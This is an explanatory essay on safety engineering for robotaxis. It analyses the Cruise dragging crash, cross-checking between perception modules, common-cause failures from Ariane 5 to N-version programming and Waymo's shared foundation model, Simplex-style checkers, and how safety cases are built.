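On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan and an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her beneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

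Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in that filing. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that the filing presents events as favourably to Cruise as possible. Cruise also redacted parts of the filing.

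| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | What the car's systems registered or did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane | Perception tracks her, and prediction puts her out of the lane in time. The car accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane, where she stops a moment later | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan meet, but planning considers only conflicts with the robotaxi's own path |
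| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A camera records the impact. Within a second, tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | The car does not brake |
| −0.3 | | Perception labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | | The car detects occupied space ahead, brakes and steers slightly right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | The collision detector registers a side impact |
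| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | The anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car moves forward, dragging her | The car begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion | The left front wheel spins and traction control activates |
| 5.8 | | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a wheel on her legs | |

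Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Its summary says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have stopped in time if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the car did.

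The system had no way to take the first collision into account. It predicted crossing paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian, but checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) replies that it is quite foreseeable that a vehicle could hit a pedestrian and throw her into another lane.

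### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision based partly on the type of object and the point of impact. The collision detector worked out the point of impact from the tracked object's position just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software's track placed her beside the car.

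A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software instead selected a stop in the outermost lane, to get the car out of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward.

The crash resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's system discarded a pedestrian's track each time her label changed. But Exponent rules out the lost label as a cause of the pullover, because the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when choosing its response. The software's mistake in this crash was about the pedestrian's position.

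Other systems in the car had evidence against that position. The car had braked for something directly in front of it a quarter of a second before impact, and that object was unlikely to have reached the car's side in that time. A camera on the left showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes also activated as the wheel ran over her, but this is weak evidence on its own because hard braking can also activate them.

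The track history was also evidence, because perception had followed this pedestrian for more than 35 seconds before losing her a few metres away. Koopman says the car acted as if it had forgotten her. A rule that a lost detection is not evidence of a person's absence would have given the planner a reason to keep the car still. The same rule would have helped with the pedestrian behind the van's mirror.

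A consistency check eventually stopped the car. As the car dragged the pedestrian, its left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the other three, and the growing difference triggered the degraded state even though the software did not identify the cause. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. But the check took four seconds from the start of the pullover, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

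With the correct position, the car would have made an emergency stop, so better agreement between the modules could have prevented the dragging. The rule that let the car move after hitting a possible pedestrian from the side would still have been there. Analysts using STPA could have found that rule by asking when pulling over is dangerous. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the lane quickly because the city had criticised them for blocking traffic, though this is not in the redacted report.

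Cruise also had remote assistants in Arizona who could have helped. The car contacted them, and they were connected within five seconds of the impact. But the car started moving again only about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and it was already pulling over by the time the assistants could see and hear what was happening.

### One variable for the current scenario

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) proposes giving all parts of a system an explicit shared record of the current situation. He presents STPD (system-theoretic process design) as an extension of STPA. He argues that STPA relies too much on engineers identifying dangerous situations in advance, and that a system should also check while it runs whether its parts still share the same assumptions.

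His main example is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2001. In his account, someone replaced the battery of a GPS unit that held the coordinates of a Taliban target. The unit reset to its default navigation mode, and its own position replaced the target's coordinates. That default is sensible for a person finding their way, but the people directing the strike were working on target acquisition.

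Harel uses the term "scenario confusion" for cases where parts of a system act on different scenarios and each behaves correctly for its own. Human factors specialists usually call such an event a mode error, meaning the operator acts as if the device were in another mode. Harel objects that this term makes the operator responsible for keeping the mode and the task matched, when the system could do it.

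His remedy is a variable called the canonical scenario representation. It holds only what the parts need in order to coordinate, which leaves out most of the system's state. A controller sets the variable, and fixed rules then assign a mode to each part. The system allows an action only if it is valid in the current scenario.

This greatly reduces the number of situations the system can enter. Six parts with four modes each can combine in 4⁶, or 4,096, ways. If engineers define five scenarios and each specifies one mode for every part, the system permits at most five of those combinations. In the Kandahar case, "target acquisition" would require the GPS unit to be in its targeting mode, and the system would not use the unit's coordinates until then.

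To change scenarios, the system enters a safe mode that permits only conservative actions, sends the new scenario to every part, and resumes normal operation once all of them have confirmed it. The system also enters safe mode if its parts disagree or if it cannot match the situation to any scenario with confidence.

An interface patch could have prevented the Kandahar error with less work. For example, the system could reject any target within a few hundred metres of the GPS unit. That rule would miss a reset that loaded some other stored point, while checking the unit's mode would catch both kinds of reset. But the GPS unit would have to report its mode to the rest of the system, which is harder to arrange when different companies make the equipment.

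In the Cruise crash, the benefit would have depended on how the controller set the variable. Engineers could define a scenario called "hit a person, position unknown", in which the brakes hold and the planner may not move the car. But if the controller had relied on the collision detector, it might have set the variable to "side impact, clear the lane", and every module would have used the wrong scenario.

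Harel also wants the system to compare its behaviour with the behaviour expected in the scenario, which might have helped here. A spinning wheel is not normal in a slow pullover. If the car had treated the traction control event at 3.8 seconds as a reason to stop, it would have reacted two seconds earlier.

### What STPD leaves open

Harel says the method depends heavily on good scenario definitions and precise rules for moving between them. Nobody at Cruise seems to have defined a scenario for a person under the car, and a shared variable cannot take a value its designers left out. Safe mode is meant to cover such gaps, but the system enters it only if it detects that something doesn't fit.

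Keeping the parts synchronised also takes time. Suppose each of six parts confirms a new scenario within 50 milliseconds in 99% of cases, independently of the others. All six will do so in 94% of cases (0.99⁶), so about one change in 17 will leave the car in safe mode for more than 50 milliseconds. This delay hardly matters when a robotaxi is letting a passenger out, but it could matter when the car needs to switch from normal driving to avoiding a collision.

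Harel says the method does not deal with software bugs, defective sensors or cyberattacks. He has yet to specify how the parts would synchronise, how engineers would measure consistency or how the system would enforce it, and he says the theory still needs empirical validation.

His historical cases cannot provide that validation. He lists 15, from the grounding of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* to an air conditioner that starts after a delay, and describes each as a mismatch between a controller's situation and that of something it relied on. But he chose them because they fit, and nearly any accident can be described this way afterwards. In one case, a pilot pulls up while the aircraft is in a stall. The pilot's picture doesn't match reality, and comparing parts of the system with each other may not reveal that. A fair test would put the shared variable into one of two otherwise identical systems,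 then delay messages and reset devices in both.

### Comparing modules on the road

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower task of detecting when perception modules disagree. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built a monitor for Baidu's Apollo driving system and tested it in a simulator. It compares the objects reported by the lidar, camera and radar modules and by the fusion module that combines them. These four outputs form six pairs, and the monitor runs three tests on each pair:

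- Do both report the same number of objects in the area that both can cover?
- Are matching objects within 2.5 metres of each other?
- Do matching objects have the same label?

No single test can identify the module at fault. If the camera module reports two objects and the lidar module three, the camera may have missed one or the lidar may have reported one that isn't there. The monitor therefore looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all 18 results. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian that the other three outputs include. The counts will differ in the three pairs that involve the camera and match in the other three. A single fault in the camera's output explains this pattern, while any explanation without a camera fault needs three faults.

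Counting objects can also hide an error. If the camera module misses the pedestrian but reports a bollard that isn't there, the totals match. The position test will catch this if the reported bollard is more than 2.5 metres from her. If it is closer, only the label test can still catch it.

Antonante and colleagues also trained versions of the monitor to learn which faults tend to produce which patterns. Some versions identified faults more accurately than simpler rules, such as always attributing the fault to the sensor that engineers rank as less reliable. The monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds, and in realistic simulated scenes they gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. The researchers designed the scenes to strain perception, so the results do not show how often the monitor would raise an alarm in ordinary traffic.

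Identifying the faulty module gets harder when several fail together. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* gives an example from localisation (working out the car's own position) in which consistency tests can identify the faulty module only if there is a single fault.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a real Volkswagen in a car park. They compared a camera-based detector with a lidar-based one, but only within a zone around the car that depends on its speed, steering and braking distance. Comparing every object would cause many unnecessary alerts, because the sensors have different ranges and most distant objects pose no immediate danger.

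In their test, Aslam and colleagues attached a picture of a car to a box and put the box in the road. The camera-based detector labelled it a truck, while the lidar-based one did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor registered the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was right because the box was in the way, although neither detector had described it correctly. The full design calls for a majority vote among several detectors, but two disagreeing detectors cannot produce a majority. The researchers describe the test as qualitative, and it provides no detection or false-alarm rate.

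*TRIM* (2026) compares a single lidar detector's internal activity across several recent frames to predict missed objects. Using several frames helps because perception often gets worse gradually, for example as a vehicle moves in front of a pedestrian. On nuScenes recordings, the monitor distinguished failures from normal operation better than a matching one that used one frame at a time. The study reports false alarms at several detection rates, which is more informative than a single figure because catching more failures usually means raising more false alarms.

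Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when tests run often. Antonante and colleagues ran their tests every 0.3 seconds, or 12,000 rounds an hour. If 1 in 1,000 rounds gave a false alarm, an invented rate, the car would have 12 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous disagreement occurred once in 1,000 hours and the monitor caught 95% of them, fewer than one alarm in 12,000 would be real.

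Engineers could require three failed rounds in a row before the car reacts. This would reduce false alarms to one in about 83,000 hours if they were independent, but a poster that confuses the camera in one frame will probably confuse it in the next, so the real improvement would be much smaller. The two extra rounds would also take 0.6 seconds, and the Cruise car had only 0.78 seconds between the pedestrian landing in its lane and the impact.

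### Choosing when to stop

Stopping at every disagreement would bring back the needless hard braking that Uber had tried to prevent with its one-second delay. Koopman treats the Cruise car's slow braking as part of a wider trade-off between phantom braking and late reactions to real obstacles. Stationary robotaxis also cause harm, and before the Cruise crash San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about them blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes.

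The right response depends on what the car is doing when its modules disagree. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm if the car carries on and the danger is real, and *S* the harm of stopping for nothing. Stopping is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, which means when

*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *H*)

On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a needless emergency stop might do a fifth as much harm as ignoring a real danger, so the car should stop only if *p* is above about 17%. If the car has already stopped after hitting someone, staying put needlessly might do only a thousandth as much harm as dragging a person, so it should stay put if *p* is above about 0.1%. These ratios are invented, but they show why the same evidence can be too weak to justify hard braking yet strong enough to keep a stopped car where it is. Harel's safe mode would need different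 conservative actions for the two cases.

Agreement between modules can be just as misleading. Suppose the lidar and radar modules both miss a pedestrian, the fusion module repeats their error, and only the camera module reports her. The camera's count differs from the other three, exactly as it would if the camera alone were wrong, so a monitor that looks for the smallest set of faults will identify the camera as faulty. A majority vote would also remove the only correct report. If a parked truck hides her from every sensor, all the counts will agree even though they omit her.

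Aslam and colleagues use a separate monitor for some of these cases. It checks whether a camera image resembles the training images, so it does not need conflicting outputs from two modules. It flagged a person lying in the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the detector on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows the detector could learn that scene, but not that it would recognise a person in another unusual position.

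Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a crash until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. This condition is stricter than agreement, and a robotaxi without a sensor covering the space beneath it would have to stay where it is until a person had checked.

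## When does shared logic make everything fail at once?

Comparing modules can expose an error in one of them, but not an error they all make. When several parts fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The risk of such failures is the most serious objection to system-wide consistency, because making parts consistent usually means having them share more, and a fault in anything they share can make them all fail at once.

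### Two identical units on Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 swerved, broke up and exploded after about 40 seconds. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

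Each unit calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, whose units ran practically the same software. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the number became too large, the conversion failed and the backup unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

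The calculation had no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but its engineers kept the function "for commonality reasons".

The Ariane 5 partners had also agreed on which of seven conversions to protect against oversized values. They left three unprotected, including this one, and agreed to omit Ariane 5's trajectory from the units' specification. Everyone therefore worked from the same false belief about how large the number could get.

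Sharing information about the units' operating limits could have prevented the accident. The board pointed out that the specification did not list these limits. If it had, engineers could have compared the largest value the software could handle with the values the new trajectory would produce, and found the problem on paper.

The backup did not help because its designers had planned for random hardware failures. If a chip burns out in one unit, the other is probably healthy, so shutting down the faulty one makes sense. But the specification required the same shutdown after a software error, and both units had contained the same error from the start. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

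Testing also missed the fault. Engineers simulated many complete flights but used software models in place of the real units, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board concluded that simulations with the real units could have revealed the failure.

### The beta factor

Identical backups still protect against failures that affect one unit at a time. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection they give. If each of two channels fails with probability *p*, and a share β of those failures has a cause that disables both, then

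P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose each channel fails 1 time in 10,000:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail about | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 time in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 1% | 1 time in 1 million | 100-fold |
| 10% | 1 time in 100,000 | 10-fold |
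| 100% | 1 time in 10,000 | None |

When β is 10%, the pair fails a thousand times more often than multiplying the two probabilities would predict. A third identical channel would hardly help, because it reduces only the chance of independent failures happening together, which is already tiny. Lowering β would help much more. For the software error on Ariane 5, β was effectively 100%.

The value of β is hard to know. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same 1-in-10,000 example and call the multiplication simplistic, because engineers have no feasible way to validate that two channels fail independently. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a pair fails less than once in 100 million uses, engineers would need about 300 million uses without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification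 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One way to lower β is to make the channels different. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works very well if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Leveson's later work produced STPA. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million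 cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Programmers working far apart still wrote versions that failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 cases, and one California version failed on all of them. If the failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed on the same case.

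Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to mistakes that several people had made independently. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The researchers found no fault in the specification. The programmers had largely found the same parts of the problem difficult.

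Diversity still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three, an improvement of about 18-fold. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been roughly 600-fold, by the same kind of calculation as before.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the development process was too casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led group had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, using the same type of data from 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own. One of those critics was in the group. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development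 environment would not greatly reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

The programs' small size is a better reason for caution. The longest had about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson acknowledge that many faults in large systems arise in the connections between components, which their experiment did not cover.

According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and people have started experimenting with them again. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students.

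### One model that drives, simulates and grades

Waymo derives its Driver, Simulator and Critic from one foundation model. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But if the Critic has the same blind spots as the Driver, it may miss the Driver's most important mistakes.

This is an inference from the design, and nobody has reported such a fault. Suppose the shared foundation model tends to encode a person lying in the road as a tarpaulin. That error could affect all three components. The Driver might brake too late. The Simulator might seldom create such a person, or create only people in positions that the Driver recognises, so tests could miss the problem. When the Critic reviewed the recorded drive, it might also classify the person as a tarpaulin and find nothing wrong with the late braking.

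The beta-factor model gives an estimate of how much shared causes could raise the risk of simultaneous failure. If the Driver, Simulator and Critic each independently mishandle 1 unusual scene in 100, all three will mishandle the same one about once in a million unusual scenes. If 10% of each component's errors have a cause common to all three, that rises to about once in 1,000.

The evidence for such a blind spot is indirect. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight program versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. But that result concerns people, and neural networks trained for different tasks could behave differently.

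There is also reason to expect the Critic to catch some of the Driver's mistakes, because Waymo adapts the foundation model separately for each task. The Critic reviews recordings, so it can also use later images, in which the person may be in plain view, while the Driver has to decide immediately. Waymo also has information from outside the model, including reports from riders and the public and its own experts' judgement.

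Waymo could test for a shared blind spot by running the Critic on recordings of mistakes that police, bus drivers and other outsiders reported, without giving it the reports. If the Critic missed a much larger share of these mistakes than of errors planted by engineers, a shared blind spot would be a likely explanation. Waymo's descriptions of the Critic don't include these miss rates.

### The same software in every car

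Cars in a fleet can also fail from a common cause. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the weakness behind Waymo's flood recall was present in two generations of its driving system. It therefore put thousands of cars at risk. But shared software also lets a company repair every car quickly. Waymo said all affected cars had received its interim update by 20 April, the day of the incident.

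Cars can also fail at the same time even when none of them has a fault. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them.

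Waymo gives its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo does not give the number of cars that got stuck or how long they waited.

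A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the company can answer 40 requests a minute, but 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. These figures are invented, but a backlog grows in any queue where requests arrive faster than people or computers can handle them.

It is sensible for one car to request confirmation in an uncertain situation. This became a problem when thousands of traffic lights went dark, because many cars needed confirmation at once from the same source. An analysis of one car would probably miss this. An STPA team that included the whole service in its control structure could ask what happens if confirmation arrives too late for many cars at once.

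Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it creates another shared input, and if that information is wrong, many cars could cross too decisively at once.

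### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's main protection against the Driver's errors on the road is what it calls an "independent onboard validation layer". According to Waymo's August 2026 account, this is a separate AI-based system that monitors every path the Driver proposes. It uses techniques including reinforcement learning to check each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

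How much an independent checker helps depends on what "independent" means. A checker with separate code can catch a planned path that would hit a pedestrian. But if perception has missed the pedestrian, a checker that uses the same model of the surroundings as the main system will miss her too, so it also needs its own way of detecting her. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about several published safety checkers for cars.

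Waymo's December 2025 account suggests that its layer depends at least partly on the system it checks. The part of the foundation model that generates paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and the model's lists of objects support safety checks while the car drives. The layer may also use other information, perhaps from its own perception, but neither account specifies any.

The independent checking layer can also fail to stop a car from acting on a danger it has detected. Waymo described the layer in December 2025, and in April 2026 one of its cars detected potentially deep water and drove into it anyway. The layer may have had no rule for deep water, or it may have classified the path as acceptable.

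### A simple part that can override a complex one

A checker is easier to trust if engineers can verify it completely. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered a design called Simplex that is based on this idea. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, while a much simpler, verified controller stays in reserve. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the system in an unsafe state. The complex controller can make any mistake without causing an accident, as long as the switch happens in time and the simple controller can handle the situation.

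Some systems suit this design well. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a particular block of airspace. Without machine learning, a conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

Cars are harder because a backup needs to know what is around the car. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, point out that nobody has built a simple controller that can do everything a self-driving car has to do, so they guard only obstacle detection. Their checker groups lidar points into objects by geometry, without a neural network. It checks only whether something is there, not whether it is a pedestrian or a post.

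Engineers can prove that this kind of checker will detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.3 metres. The checker is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.9 metres high from 30 metres away, but one 0.5 metres high only from 10 metres. If the brakes take half a second to engage and then slow the car by 6 metres per second squared, the car can travel at up to about 36 mph and still stop for the taller obstacle, but only about 19 mph for the shorter one. For anything under 0.3 metres high, which might include a person lying down, there is no guarantee at any speed.

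The checker's simplicity also makes it crude. The basic version, Perception Simplex, has no lane information, so it may brake hard for an object beside the car's path. Bloomfield and Rushby add that emergency braking covers only some hazards, since cars also collide from the side and can block ambulances without hitting anything.

### When the checker may use learned outputs

The learned system usually locates the lanes correctly. Letting the checker use that information would reduce needless braking, but an error in it could then affect both the checker and the system it is supposed to guard. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when the checker can use the information without losing the guarantee.

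In a graph of the software, arrows show where one function's fault can spread to another. Whether shared logic makes everything fail at once depends on how a learned function connects to the learned obstacle detector that the checker guards.

| The learned function's connection to the obstacle detector | Example | May the checker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| No path of arrows in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
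| It feeds the obstacle detector | Early processing of sensor data | No, because one fault could mislead both the detector and the checker |
| It uses the obstacle detector's output | Planning | Left for future work, because it would create a loop |

Let *D* stand for the obstacle detector, *B* for lane detection and *A* for the final driving command, with 1 meaning faulty and 0 meaning correct. The theorem for lane detection is

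P(*A* = 1 | *B* = 0, *D* = 1) = 0

If the obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the fault cannot reach the driving command. Lane detection is the only new source of error in the checker, so if it is correct, the checker still catches the missed obstacle.

The guarantee does not cover failures of both functions. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the driving command directly, *f*₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does so with no checker, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the checker. If both functions are faulty, the probability of a faulty command is

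*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, this is 70%. It would be 50% with a checker that ignored lanes and 90% with no checker. Using the learned output therefore makes the car less safe when both functions fail, but it reduces needless braking the rest of the time.

The proof and its application to cars also rest on several assumptions. The checker must never approve an unsafe action and must always have a safe one available. All sensors must work, so the guarantee does not cover a lidar fault that affects both the checker and the learned system. Obstacles must be stationary or moving away from the car, which excludes a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

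Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. They recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with a parked obstacle present to simulate the system missing it. Each version drove each scene ten times.

| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided 10 times | Finished 10 times |
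| With a checker that ignores lanes | Stopped safely 10 times | Finished once |
| With a checker that uses learned lane detection | Stopped safely 10 times | Finished 7 times |

No version hit the obstacle in the next lane. The lane information let the checker ease off the accelerator for that obstacle instead of braking hard, so the car finished far more often. The runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone.

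Information can also pass from the checker to the planner. When the checker detects a missed obstacle, it can report it and request a new path, then brake only if the new path is still unsafe. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions together in one driving system.

For a system with a shared learned representation, the theorem's biggest weakness is its definition of "independent". It requires only that no path of arrows runs between lane detection and obstacle detection, so a common encoder could feed both without violating it. The test system is an end-to-end model that produces both outputs. If an encoder fault corrupts both at once, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car's situation.

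The beta factor can be used to estimate how often this might happen. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection each fail 1 time in 10,000. If their failures are independent, lane detection will be wrong in only 1 in 10,000 of the cases where obstacle detection fails, so the guarantee will nearly always apply. If 10% of their failures have a common cause, the guarantee will not apply in about 1 in 10 of those cases. Engineers would need to measure how often the two fail together before relying on the guarantee, because they cannot work this out from a diagram of the software.

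If the main system and the checker don't share perception, they may interpret the same scene differently. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. The main system therefore has to plan for the backup's likely reaction. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a third system between the two, with its own perception, which could treat the box as an unknown object and change lanes before the backup has to brake.

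## How are the two approaches combined in one safety argument?

A company with a hazard list, interface contracts, a jointly trained model and a checker still has to decide whether together they justify putting the car on a public road. Engineers usually set out their reasons in a safety case, the kind of document that did little good on the Nimrod. It consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car can stop for a person who steps out from behind a parked van". The evidence might be a test result, a calculation or a record from the road. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Teams are often tempted to leave the argument out because the connection seems obvious.

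A good safety case also lists reasons its claims might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, if all the braking tests were done in dry weather, the team can test in the rain, limit the claim to dry roads or record the doubt as unresolved. People who have to argue that their own car is safe tend to look for support and stop once they have enough, so someone with no stake in the launch should write at least some of the defeaters.

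### A safety case for the parked van

Suppose the top claim is that the robotaxi's risk of hitting a person who steps out from behind a parked vehicle is acceptably low. The team might support it with four narrower claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the ways in which the car could hit such a person | An STPA and an FMEA by separate analysts | Both may omit the same cause |
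| The car can stop for anyone who first becomes visible at least 8 metres ahead | An interface contract that limits delay, and a speed cap calculated from it | People may appear closer than 8 metres |
| If the main system misses the person, an independent checker brakes | Tests in which engineers suppress the main system's detections | The checker may miss the person for the same reason |
| The car behaves on the road as the other claims predict | Records of encounters beside parked vehicles | The records may be few, or come from older software |

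The speed cap depends on the contract. With a total delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at *v* metres per second needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres to stop. It can therefore stop within 8 metres at speeds up to 7.2 metres per second, or about 16 mph. At 17 mph it would need 8.6 metres.

Road data can show whether 8 metres is a sensible distance. If recordings show that 1 person in 50 first becomes visible closer than that, the stopping claim is still true but does not cover those people. If someone appeared 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 16 mph, the car would still be moving at about 10 mph when it hit them. The team could lower the speed cap, or look for evidence that impacts at 10 mph rarely cause serious injury.

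If the hazard analysts overlooked the tracking fault behind the van's mirror, the car could meet its delay limit, pass its checker tests and still release the brakes too early. Good evidence for the stopping claim would then make people too confident in the top claim. A complete hazard list is also not enough, because engineers must still build the safeguards and show that they work.

### Building the argument during development

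Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe how to build such an argument alongside the system itself. They work at the University of York, and one of them is John McDermid, whose advice on safety cases Haddon-Cave endorsed. The method has eight stages, and at the end of each the team completes a template for part of the argument. For the robotaxi, the stages would look like this:

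1. The team defines what the car does by itself, where it does so and which scenarios it will meet there. If the car will drive past parked vans on school streets, this is where the team has to say so.
2. The team examines the car's interactions with its surroundings and the decisions it makes, identifies hazardous scenarios and validates the list.
3. The team writes a safe operating concept, which sets requirements and limits for the whole car. One might be that it can always stop within the road it knows to be clear.
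4. The team turns the concept into safety requirements for the parts, such as a limit of 0.2 seconds on perception's delay.
5. The team creates a design and justifies it against those requirements.
6. The team looks for hazardous failures in the design, such as a tracker that drops hidden people, and decides how to deal with them.
7. The team plans for operation outside the intended conditions, including how the car recognises the boundary and what it does to keep risk low beyond it.
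8. The team verifies the subsystems and the whole car.

Stages 4 to 6 repeat at each level of the design. Hazard analysis appears in stages 2 and 6. System-wide consistency comes from the single description of the operating context and from a rule that requirements at each level must preserve the intent of those at higher levels and link back to them. Hawkins and colleagues also expect engineers to search for common-cause failures throughout.

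The templates mark certain points where the team has to argue separately for its confidence in an item. One such point is the hazard list, so the team has to explain why the list is good enough, as well as show that it has dealt with every entry. In the van example, it could report how many hazards each of two analysts missed, though this would not reveal a hazard that both missed.

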